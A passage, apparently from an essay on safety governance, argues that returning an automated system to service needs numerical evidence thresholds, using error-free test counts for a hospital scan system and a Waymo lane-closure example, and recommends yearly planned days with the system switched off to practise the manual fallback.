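The conditions for returning a system to service need numerical thresholds. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that California's regulator will keep its ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but the regulator has not said publicly how much evidence that requires. With 150 answered cases and no errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 2 percent. The 300 closures support a limit of 1 percent on the rate of entering a closed lane. That limit still allows one entry in every hundred closures, so a company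 whose cars pass thousands of closures a month would need a much larger test or a second protection, such as a live map of closed lanes.

Staff should also practise the fallback. A hospital that has relied on the system for two years may no longer have enough doctors to read every scan, and it should check whether it does by switching the system off for a planned day each year.
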